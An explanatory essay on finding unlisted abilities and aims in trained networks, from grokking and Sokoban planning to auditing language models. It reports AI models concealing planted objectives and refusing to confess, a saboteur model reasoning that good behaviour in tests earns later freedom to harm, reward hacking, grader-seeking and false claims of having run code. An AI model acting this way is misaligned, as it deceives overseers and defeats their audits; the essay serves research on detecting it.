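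"The code" of such a system can mean either the training program or the weights that training produces. The training program is short. It sets out how the units connect, what the network trains on and how to score the results, and gradient descent then changes the weights to improve the score. A reader can see from the program what its author wanted, and can guess that the network will do well on its training material. But the program contains no method for doing the task, and it doesn't specify how the network will behave in situations that the training material left out.

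The weights and the layout of the connections determine the network's output for every input, and so everything it can do. But the weights have no names or comments to explain them, and even a small network has hundreds of thousands. The usual way to find out which weights a training program produces is to run it, and a different random start produces different weights.

### Addition on a circle

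One of the best-understood trained networks does clock arithmetic. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 makes 37. For *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to do these sums. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113) and kept the rest for testing.

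The network soon got every practice question right, but its accuracy on the test questions stayed low, as if it had only memorised the answers. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the practice questions), test accuracy rose steeply to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had described this kind of delayed jump in 2022 and called it *grokking*.

By examining the finished weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the network adds:

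1. It turns each number *a* into an angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, called the frequency, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Counting up by one moves a hand *k*/113 of a turn around a dial.
2. It combines the two numbers with the school formulas cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and sin *w*(*a* + *b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
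3. For each possible answer *c*, it computes cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which is 1 for the right answer and less for every other.
4. It does this for five frequencies at once and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

Starting again after 112 needs no extra step, because 113 moves of *k*/113 of a turn bring the hand back to where it began.

A single frequency would give the right answer only a tiny lead. With *k* = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 and the hand stops just one 113th of a turn short of a full circle. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5, the answer that is 8 too high totals 1.40, and no wrong answer gets more than 2.59. (The paper does not make this calculation.)

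A sum of five such cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. But a formula can fit the outputs of a network that computes them another way, so the researchers also removed parts of the computation. They measured the *loss*, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Erasing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while erasing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. When they deleted only the ten quantities that carry the five cosines and five sines from the activity of the network's units, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the ln 113 ≈ 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

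### A skill that formed before it showed

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the frequencies, they could go back over the training run and measure when the circle method had appeared. They used two *progress measures*. To calculate *restricted loss*, they kept only the five key frequencies in the outputs, to see how well the circle method did by itself. To calculate *excluded loss*, they removed only those frequencies and tested the network on its practice questions, to see how well it did without the method.

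| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | starts to fall | rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the middle phase, the network relied more and more on the circle method for its practice questions. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains in its summary of the work that the test results did not show this because the memorised answers were still adding noise. Accuracy jumped only when the network shed those answers. Someone who recorded only test accuracy for the first 9,000 epochs would have concluded that the network was learning nothing general.

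One number in the training program causes the shedding. It sets the strength of *weight decay*, a rule that keeps shrinking every weight. The circle method needs less total weight than a memorised list, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks never switched from the list to the circle method. Someone reading the training program would see the number but have little reason to expect it to lead to sines and cosines.

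These measures work only in hindsight. Nanda and colleagues had to know the final frequencies before they could calculate either loss, and they say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that they found between three and eight frequencies in networks of this type, so a new run might not use the same five.

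### How far the reading goes

This result is the strongest argument against the view that inspecting a trained network is hopeless. People read a particular set of weights, recovered an algorithm that nobody had put in the training program, and confirmed it by taking the network apart. Rice's theorem doesn't forbid this, because it only rules out a method that works for every program.

The task was small enough, though, that anyone can test the network on all 12,769 questions and see exactly what it does. Reading the weights was necessary only to learn how the network does this and when the method formed. The account is also approximate, because 79 of the 512 units in the network's main layer do not closely follow a single frequency. Nanda and colleagues stress that the analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task.

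Later work has extended and complicated the study. *A Toy Model of Universality* generalises the method to other operations, such as combining permutations. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that exact analysis is harder for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because not all of them have a known formula to look for. It instead tracks two rougher measures, including how few frequencies dominate the weights. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds a small set of frequencies in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs in sequence.

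But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* notes that changing the training settings can lead to a different circuit for the same sums, so someone who has read one network can't assume that the next one works the same way. The paper looks for a more abstract description that fits all of these circuits. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses a "lottery ticket mechanism" to explain how gradient descent gets from random weights to these frequencies. If such theories extend to other tasks, people may be able to learn more about a network's abilities from its training program than they can now.

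### Plans in a puzzle-playing network

Researchers trained their network to add numbers, but networks trained on the puzzle game Sokoban learned something that no one had built in or directly rewarded. In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC on this game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. The training was *model-free*, meaning the network had no component for predicting the results of its actions. Yet it played as well as systems with such a component, and it solved more puzzles when given a few extra computing steps before moving. This suggested planning, but a large collection of good habits might have produced the same behaviour.

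Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC network. The network has three layers, each of which holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. They trained *linear probes*, formulas that take a weighted sum of those 32 numbers, to predict whether the player would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted from which side the player would next step onto it. Both kinds did far better than probes that received only the board position, so the network's numbers already encoded much of what the player would later do.

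The predictions formed routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board as arrows. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they sometimes changed when one turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate with each round of computation.

A probe can pick up information that a network contains but never uses. To test for this, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long route, and edited the network to make it take the long one. A probe has a list of 32 weights for each of its possible predictions. On the squares of the short route, they added the list for "never" to the network's own 32 numbers, and at the start of the long route they added the list for the desired direction. Their null model used random lists of about the same size. These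 are the shares of levels in which the network then solved the puzzle by the long route:

| Layer edited | Player's route, probe lists | Player's route, random lists | Box's route, probe lists | Box's route, random lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random lists did surprisingly well on average, and their success varied widely from list to list. The evidence is therefore weakest for boxes in the first layer and very strong for the third layer. Bush and colleagues also examined the network at 50 points early in its training. The better the probes could read its plans, the more the network gained from extra computing time.

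### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues had also been studying a DRC network of their own, with 1.29 million weights. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), they could predict its pushes of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also found that the network sometimes walks in circles before making a push it can't undo, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times. When the researchers retrained the network with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty, it spent as many steps on such delays but stood still for more of them. Pacing apparently gives the network time to compute.

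Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found that much of the plan can be read without a probe. The network has 96 *channels*, 32 in each layer, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. In some channels, a high number on a square means that a box there will go in a particular direction (up, down, left or right).

The weights show how the network builds such a plan. Suppose a box is at the left end of a corridor and a target is at the right end. The network first puts high numbers in a "right" channel at the box and next to the target. A small set of weights, the same for every square, then spreads these numbers one square at a time, forwards from the box and backwards from the target, until the two stretches meet. If there is a wall in between, the network puts a negative number there. The same weights spread that number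 back along the route and erase the route, so that another can form. If there are two possible routes for the same box, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher numbers remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account with several kinds of edit:

- They repeatedly wiped the memory of the 59 channels that seemed to hold plans, and the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 cost 10.5%, while wiping 37 of the plan channels at random cost 41.3%.
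- They wrote a different direction into the channels for boxes, and the player took a different action in 86.3% of cases.
- They cut the weights through which two directions suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.
- They multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the network solved a puzzle on a 40-by-40 board, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

The last edit is especially convincing because it improved the network in a way that only someone who understood those weights would have thought of. The group found the same main mechanisms in four other networks that it trained separately. But 21 of the 96 channels are still unexplained, so this network is less fully understood than the adding network.

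The training program contains nothing about plans, but it specifies that the network keeps separate numbers for each square and updates them from neighbouring squares. Bush and colleagues therefore chose to probe square by square. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks the Sokoban findings into a checklist, which includes whether a probe of a single square can recover the plan and whether the predictions reach several steps ahead.

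### The coin at the end of the level

Networks trained on CoinRun, a simple video game, developed a surprising aim. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained them for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels. In each level, a character starts on the left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only points available, and ends the level. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

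The researchers then put the coin in random places. The character still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The paper gives the failure rates only in a graph, which includes as a baseline a character that can't see the coin and sometimes touches it by accident. The trained network missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so the coin may have influenced it slightly.

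More training of the same kind would not have corrected this. In the training levels, a character that heads for the coin and one that heads for the right-hand end both finish at the coin and earn the same 10 points. Gradient descent adjusts the weights according to the points, so the scores could not determine which aim the network learned. It learned to go right because that is easier to learn than recognising a coin and steering towards it.

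Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. In those levels, a network that ignores the coin loses points. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough to make networks go for coins anywhere.

"Go to the wall" describes the network's behavior in the training levels as well as "go right" does. To distinguish between the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The character reached it 114 times and ran through it every time. The network also has a second output, the *critic*, which estimates future points and guides the training. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to it. The two outputs had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, moving right in one case and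 reaching the wall in the other.

Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralisation* for cases where a trained system keeps its skill in a new setting but uses it for an unintended aim. To make "aim" precise, they use Orseau and colleagues' calculation, which compares agents with devices. A system misgeneralises its goal if it scores badly in the new setting while its path is more probable for an agent than for a device. On a small grid, the calculation put the probability of an agent at 99.99% for paths that led to the goal's old position, and at about 7% for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. However, the researchers constructed those paths by hand, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings. For CoinRun, the evidence of goal misgeneralisation is the system's behaviour and the wall test.

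The difference from ordinary failure affects how to fix the problem. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) point out in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that if a system plans towards the wrong goal, making it better at predicting the world can make the problem worse, because it will pursue that goal more competently.

It is not always clear whether the network has made a mistake. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a network learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When tested in a maze with a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. The training had not established whether colour or shape mattered, so this is a mistake only if the designers intended the network to seek lines.

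In such small games, the remedy is known. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a further approach, in which a network continues to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere but receives no points there. Such levels can show that the two aims lead to different behavior, but not which one the designers meant, so the learning method has to supply that preference itself. In larger systems, the difficulty is noticing beforehand which two aims the training has failed to separate.

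### Searching inside the network

Two years before the CoinRun experiments, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) described a hypothetical network trained in mazes where every door is red. The network might learn to go to doors or to red things, and only a maze with blue doors would show which. The paper focused on one way this could happen, in which the trained network itself searches for actions that meet a goal it learned in training.

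"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an *optimiser* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights. A network produced by training is a *mesa-optimiser* if it is also an optimiser. Its internal objective is one that worked in training, and it may differ from the objective the programmers wrote.

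CoinRun is evidence for goal misgeneralisation but not for mesa-optimisation, as Langosco and colleagues say. A network that had only learned to press "right" and jump at obstacles would behave the same way, without searching through anything. Whether a system is a mesa-optimiser depends on how it computes its actions, so we can't tell from its behaviour alone.

The Sokoban network is a much better candidate, although researchers have interpreted the evidence in opposite ways. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that it does not search by comparing several plans. They had looked for a representation of how good each plan was and found none. In 2025 a partly different team from the same organisation examined the network's channels and concluded that it is a mesa-optimiser. They cite the competing routes and argue that the size of the numbers along a route acts as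 its value.

The later paper has better evidence. It makes a strong case that the network develops rival routes and chooses between them, but it is less clear that the network represents an objective. The training reward deducts 0.1 points per step, yet the numbers in the channels do not reflect a route's length. The network usually chooses the shorter route because that route connects box and target first, and the researchers used this to make the player take the longer of two routes. The network more easily meets the looser test of Ngo and colleagues, which requires a system to represent outcomes, predict which plans lead to them and consistently choose plans that lead to the outcomes it favours.

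The definition of an optimiser shouldn't cover every program that scores a set of options and picks the highest. The adding network does this with 113 possible answers, and image classifiers do it with their labels, but Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not in general optimisers. The adding network is therefore not evidence that networks learn to be optimisers. It also isn't evidence that they learn aims that turn out to be wrong in new settings, because it has no such aim. It does show that people can read the method a network has learned.

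The Sokoban network does not show goal misgeneralisation either. It does not favour shorter routes, which is a small departure from the training reward, but it still solves the puzzles. Researchers could look for planning and goal misgeneralisation together by training a similar network on boards where the targets are always in the same corner, then testing it on boards where they are elsewhere. In the existing network, the routes in the channels grow backwards from the targets. If the new network's routes started from the empty corner instead, researchers would see the wrong aim in its plan before the player moved.

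## Large language models: searching for abilities and objectives nobody listed

Anyone can test the clock-arithmetic network on every possible sum, but a large language model accepts any text, so it has too many possible inputs to test them all. In the longest stage of its training, developers train it only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a huge body of human writing. They don't specify arithmetic, translation or programming as goals in this stage, yet trained models do all three. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Nobody has a complete list of what such a model can do, so researchers have to search for its abilities and aims.

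### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the small ones. One example is adding three-digit numbers. According to figures from a survey cited in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025), a model with 6 billion weights got 1% of such sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

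Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that some of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a model has to give a ten-digit answer, gets each digit right with probability *p* regardless of the others, and scores only if the whole answer is right. Its chance of scoring is *p*<sup>10</sup>:

| Accuracy per digit | Digits right on average | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 10.7% |
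| 0.9 | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The number of correct digits rises by 1.0 and then by 0.9, while the score for whole answers rises by 24 points and then by 56.

The same reasoning can be applied to the three-digit sums, though none of these papers does so. If the answers have four digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of about 32%, 53% and 95%. The second model is about twice the size of the first, but the third is more than 13 times the size of the second. The score for whole answers rises by about 6 points per doubling in size between the first two models and by 19 points between the last two. Per-digit accuracy rises by 19 points per doubling and then by 11, so this measure shows no sudden jump. The calculation is rough, because a missed carry can make more than one digit wrong.

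The ability is still real, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and the largest model got most sums right. But how suddenly it appears depends on what is measured, and measuring accuracy per digit in smaller models can give advance warning. Krakauer and colleagues add that other researchers doubt how many of the reported jumps the choice of measure explains. Another proposal is that larger models are simply better at using examples in the prompt and following instructions, and that this improvement is predictable.

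### Three claims about emergence

Krakauer and colleagues find that writing about language models uses "emergence" for three different claims: that an ability improves sharply as models grow, that a model can do something nobody specifically trained it to do, and that a model trained only to predict text forms an internal model of the world. They judge the evidence for all three incomplete.

The second claim comes closest to describing an unspecified ability. It doesn't depend on the first, because an ability nobody listed can still grow smoothly. To support it, researchers would have to show that the ability is general, that the model isn't relying on memorised text or a shortcut, that simpler models lack the ability, and that the training gave no reason to expect it.

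The best-known example of the third claim is a network trained on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, although nobody had given it one. A later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network uses it to predict moves. They want to reserve the word "emergence" for cases in which a simpler description of a network's internal workings explains what it does, much as pressure and flow describe a liquid without mentioning its molecules. By that standard, the clock-arithmetic network is a stronger case than most abilities of language models, because five frequencies explain most of its behaviour.

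Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, takes the opposite view, that these abilities are genuinely emergent because nobody can derive them from the activity of single neurons. He contrasts neural networks with Turing machines, whose runs people can trace step by step and whose behaviour he regards as predictable. The Turing machine Antihydra is a counterexample, since anyone can trace its steps but nobody knows whether it halts. A trained network with fixed weights is also deterministic, as Havlík accepts, so its arithmetic can be traced too. People still mostly lack an account of those steps that they can understand, but this may not be permanent.

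### Why a failed test is weak evidence

*Elicitation* means getting a system to show what it can do. Failing a test with one prompt, under one set of conditions, doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. The model may have misinterpreted the question, had no room to write out its working, or learned in training not to give the answer.

Changing only the prompt can change a model's test score. Models often do better on problems with several steps if the prompt asks them to write out their reasoning. This helps because each word a model writes becomes part of its input for the next one, so it can use the steps it has already written. Tools can make a larger difference. A model that multiplies ten-digit numbers badly will usually get the right answer if it can write and run a short program. The score then measures the model and the tool together, so testers need to know which tools users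 will have.

A third method is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues studied "password-locked" models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. A tester who tried only prompts without the password would have concluded that the models lacked the skill. A small amount of fine-tuning brought these skills out, as Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) recount in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*.

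But fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. If someone trains a model on thousands of chess games and it then plays chess, this doesn't show that it could play before. Kane and colleagues try to separate the two cases by making learning harder. They allow the training to change only a random fraction *p* of the trainable weights, and calculate

*R* = (score with a fraction *p* free to change) / (score with all of them free to change)

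Kane and colleagues expect *R* to be higher for a behaviour that the model already has. To test this, they made five pairs of models from a single model with 8 billion weights. In each pair, one model behaved badly only when its instructions implied that nobody was checking its answers, and the other never did. One of the badly behaved models, for example, left out obvious dangers when giving advice. Ten methods of prompting for the bad behaviour failed to tell the paired models apart. They then trained both models in each pair on 450 examples of the behaviour, allowing 5% of the weights to change. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour then showed more of it than the other model. Neither model learned anything when too few weights could change, and both learned the behaviour when too many could.

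Kane and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a public model that sometimes produces false claims of having run code when it has no means of running any. Their ordinary test prompts never produced these claims. With 5% of the weights free, *R* was 0.64 for the false claims but 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. This result is harder to interpret than those for the five pairs. Developers probably train models more heavily against rage and drug advice than against false claims about code, so the false claims may just be easier to teach. Running the same test on a model that doesn't produce such claims would help to settle this. They made a comparison of this kind for Gemma, a Google model that produces distressed replies in long conversations, and Gemma recovered that behaviour with fewer free weights than two other models.

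The method has no established error rate. It also requires examples of the behaviour, so auditors can use it only to check for something they already suspect.

### A model that writes the tests

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, let one language model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The procedure resembles the curiosity-driven searches of gene networks, with tasks in place of starting conditions:

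1. Start an archive with a few trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting.
2. Show the scientist a random sample from the archive and ask for a new family of tasks. The scientist writes it as a Python program that contains instructions, several specific cases and a way to score the answers.
3. Have the scientist check the program for errors, see how easily the subject solves the tasks, and adjust the difficulty.
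4. Find the most similar tasks in the archive, and discard the new family unless the scientist judges it "interestingly new".
5. Let the subject try each task several times. The program scores tasks with a single right answer, and a language model judges the rest.
6. Store the tasks and results, recording consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a failure mode.

With OpenAI's GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, for about 10 cents per task. About a fifth of the proposals were still new at the end, so the search had not run out of new tasks. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and the same subject, the search produced 2,873 tasks. The number of tasks found therefore depends on the scientist as well as on what the subject can do.

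Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the GPT-4o tasks clear and valid. The automatic scores agreed well with human judgements (F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). They were slightly too high overall, and agreement was lower on very difficult tasks, where an unsuspected ability would be most interesting.

Two of the paper's own examples show that an automatic search can mislabel a result. One is a supposed failure to follow simple instructions. GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each word, and then replace "dog" with "cat". Its answer still contained "Dog". But the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so a program that followed the instructions literally would also have left the word alone. The other example is a supposed success at working out a solid from three views of it. GPT-4o described a solid, but on a plain reading no solid fits the views,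 because the front view shows a square 4 units high below a triangle 3 units high, which makes 7, while the side view gives a total height of 5.

Researchers can use the same kind of search to look for unwanted behaviour. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, searched for single prompts that set off harmful or strange answers in six models whose weights anyone can download. They found more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour, some appearing in 1% of responses and others in almost all of them. One model answered in Russian when asked in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. The automatic search also exploited flaws in the scoring rules. An early version of the judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as encouraging self-harm, so people reviewed the results over several rounds and had the rules corrected.

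OpenAI uses AI reviewers to look through millions of real conversations. It found that conversations in which the user's mood worsens are about twice as likely to contain violations of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Tracking the user's mood can reveal faults that nobody has named in advance. It misses faults that users don't notice, but the AI reviewers found some of those too.

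### Planted objectives

An objective is harder to find than an ability, because the same behaviour can serve several objectives. Networks trained on CoinRun seemed to go for the coin until researchers moved it. To test how well auditors can identify a language model's objective, researchers plant one and ask the auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models make, such as giving high marks to recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these errors and conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited errors it had only read about, which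 suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and the fourth could only send it prompts. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three teams with access found the objective and the fourth did not. Access probably helped, since the successful teams searched the training data and examined the model's internal activity, but only one team lacked it, so differences in skill or luck could also explain the result.

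An objective like the planted one can also arise without anyone planting it. OpenAI calls a model "reward-seeking" if it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. OpenAI reports that, at intermediate stages of training, several frontier models reasoned explicitly about what their grader would reward. Such reasoning is not enough to show that a model aims to please its grader. Similarly, a student who thinks about the examiner may also want to learn the subject.

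Human auditors can't repeat a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI investigator. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, a bias against AI regulation and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests. They used two methods of planting each behaviour and two methods of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The investigator made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools:

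| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results of a standard set of test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus starting the model's answers for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |

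The helper model writes many varied prompts for the investigator, which rarely made good use of these techniques by itself. Steering the models towards honesty, by adding a fixed pattern to their internal activity, made results worse because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. The standard test conversations helped the investigator detect some behaviours but made others harder to detect. With them, it detected excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, and a planted concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60.

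The success rate also depends on how the model was trained. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, models that had learned their behaviour from documents about it and received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. On that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The 58.0% therefore depends partly on which models are in the benchmark. A useful baseline would be an investigator that makes ten guesses without questioning the model. Some of its guesses would be right, because flattery and deference are well-known faults of language models.

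Human auditors can still notice things that automated ones miss. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to study the results and classified all five models correctly. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, but the researcher was also more than 97% confident about each saboteur and had found clear examples of sabotage.

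The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually marked the incriminating conversations correctly, but the evidence was lost when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of conversations. An average is a poor way to detect rare behaviour, even when every measurement is right. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

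Planted objectives may also be easier to find than those that arise by accident. After its models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic concluded that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. The company had never tested its models on a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope.

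### Narrow training with broad effects

A model can also show an unwanted aim well beyond the examples it learned from. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exchanges in which the assistant supplied insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, with some endorsing harm to people or AI control over humans. The original model gave no such answers. The researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

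The most informative control used the same insecure code, but in each exchange the user asked for it for a computer security class. A model trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned, so the misalignment depended on the apparent intention behind the code as well as the code itself.

Other kinds of data have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. This rate may differ from GPT-4o's 20% because of the questions and scoring as well as the models and data.

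A model can become misaligned without anyone writing bad examples for it to learn from. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real Anthropic training tasks. It learned to get high scores without doing the tasks properly, and then became misaligned in other situations too. When the researchers told the model during training that such cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misalignment disappeared.

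One explanation is that the training examples fit two descriptions. An assistant that supplies insecure code may be following a narrow rule about code, or it may be the kind of assistant that harms its users. Training rewards both equally, just as it rewarded heading for the coin and heading right equally in CoinRun. Human writing contains many malicious characters, so a model that has learned to imitate them may need only a small change to behave like one. The class on computer security and the permission to cheat both make the second description fit poorly, which would explain why the wider misalignment did not appear.

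In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a test question before the narrow training could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. The training also shifted this activity in similar directions for training prompts and unrelated test questions. Both results fit the idea that narrow training adjusts something the model already had. Zhang and colleagues also tried different training schedules to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the wider misalignment, but found no strong examples.

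The steering experiment on Llama suggests that the narrow training did not erase the old behaviour. The researchers took a pattern of activity associated with honesty from the original model and added it to the misaligned one. The rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, depending on the method. With this pattern added, the misaligned model also did better than the original on a separate test of honesty. But about half of the misaligned answers remained, so a loss of honesty is at most part of the explanation.

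### What learning from human text changes

Testing a language model is in many ways like testing a simple program. In both cases, a tester has to choose an observable, look for rare behaviour and compare the result with a null model. The training code also leaves open much about how the trained model will turn out. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing one of a network's starting weights by about 10<sup>−10</sup> affected the outcome as much as randomly choosing all the starting weights again.

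Simple programs and language models differ in where their abilities come from. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish "knowledge-out" systems, in which simple parts following simple rules produce complex behaviour, from "knowledge-in" systems, which take in complex structure from their surroundings. Langton's ant is a knowledge-out system. It starts with two rules and a white grid, so its highway can't be a copy of anything. A language model is a knowledge-in system, and its training text contains worked sums, computer programs, legal arguments and stories about deceitful machines. It may therefore have learned an ability its developers never listed from thousands of writers who demonstrated it.

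In the automated search, GPT-4o solved a logic puzzle with 17 clues. Lu and colleagues could not find that version online, so GPT-4o had probably not memorised the answer. But puzzles of this type and explanations of how to solve them are common, so the success is good evidence that the model can apply a method to new clues but weak evidence that it invented the method. The clock-arithmetic network is easier to judge because its training data contained only sums and their answers, so it can't have copied its use of sines and cosines from an example. Researchers could test a language model in a similar way by removing all such puzzles and their solutions from its training text, though this would be expensive for a large model and some related text would probably remain.

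Training on human text also makes it possible to question a model about itself. The models in AuditBench often admitted their hidden behaviour when asked, until Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. An admission can therefore be a useful lead, but a denial is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Training text about tests can also affect test results. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' conversations, a saboteur model considered whether its situation was real or a test, and reasoned that behaving well in a test might earn it more freedom to do harm later. The Avida programs that "played dead" responded to particular inputs, whereas this model's written reasoning explicitly mentioned testing.

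Unlike Langton's ant, a language model has training data that auditors can also search. They can look for subjects that nobody thought to test, where the model may have unlisted abilities, or for documents that might have suggested an unwanted aim, as the teams with access to the data could in the experiment by Marks and colleagues.
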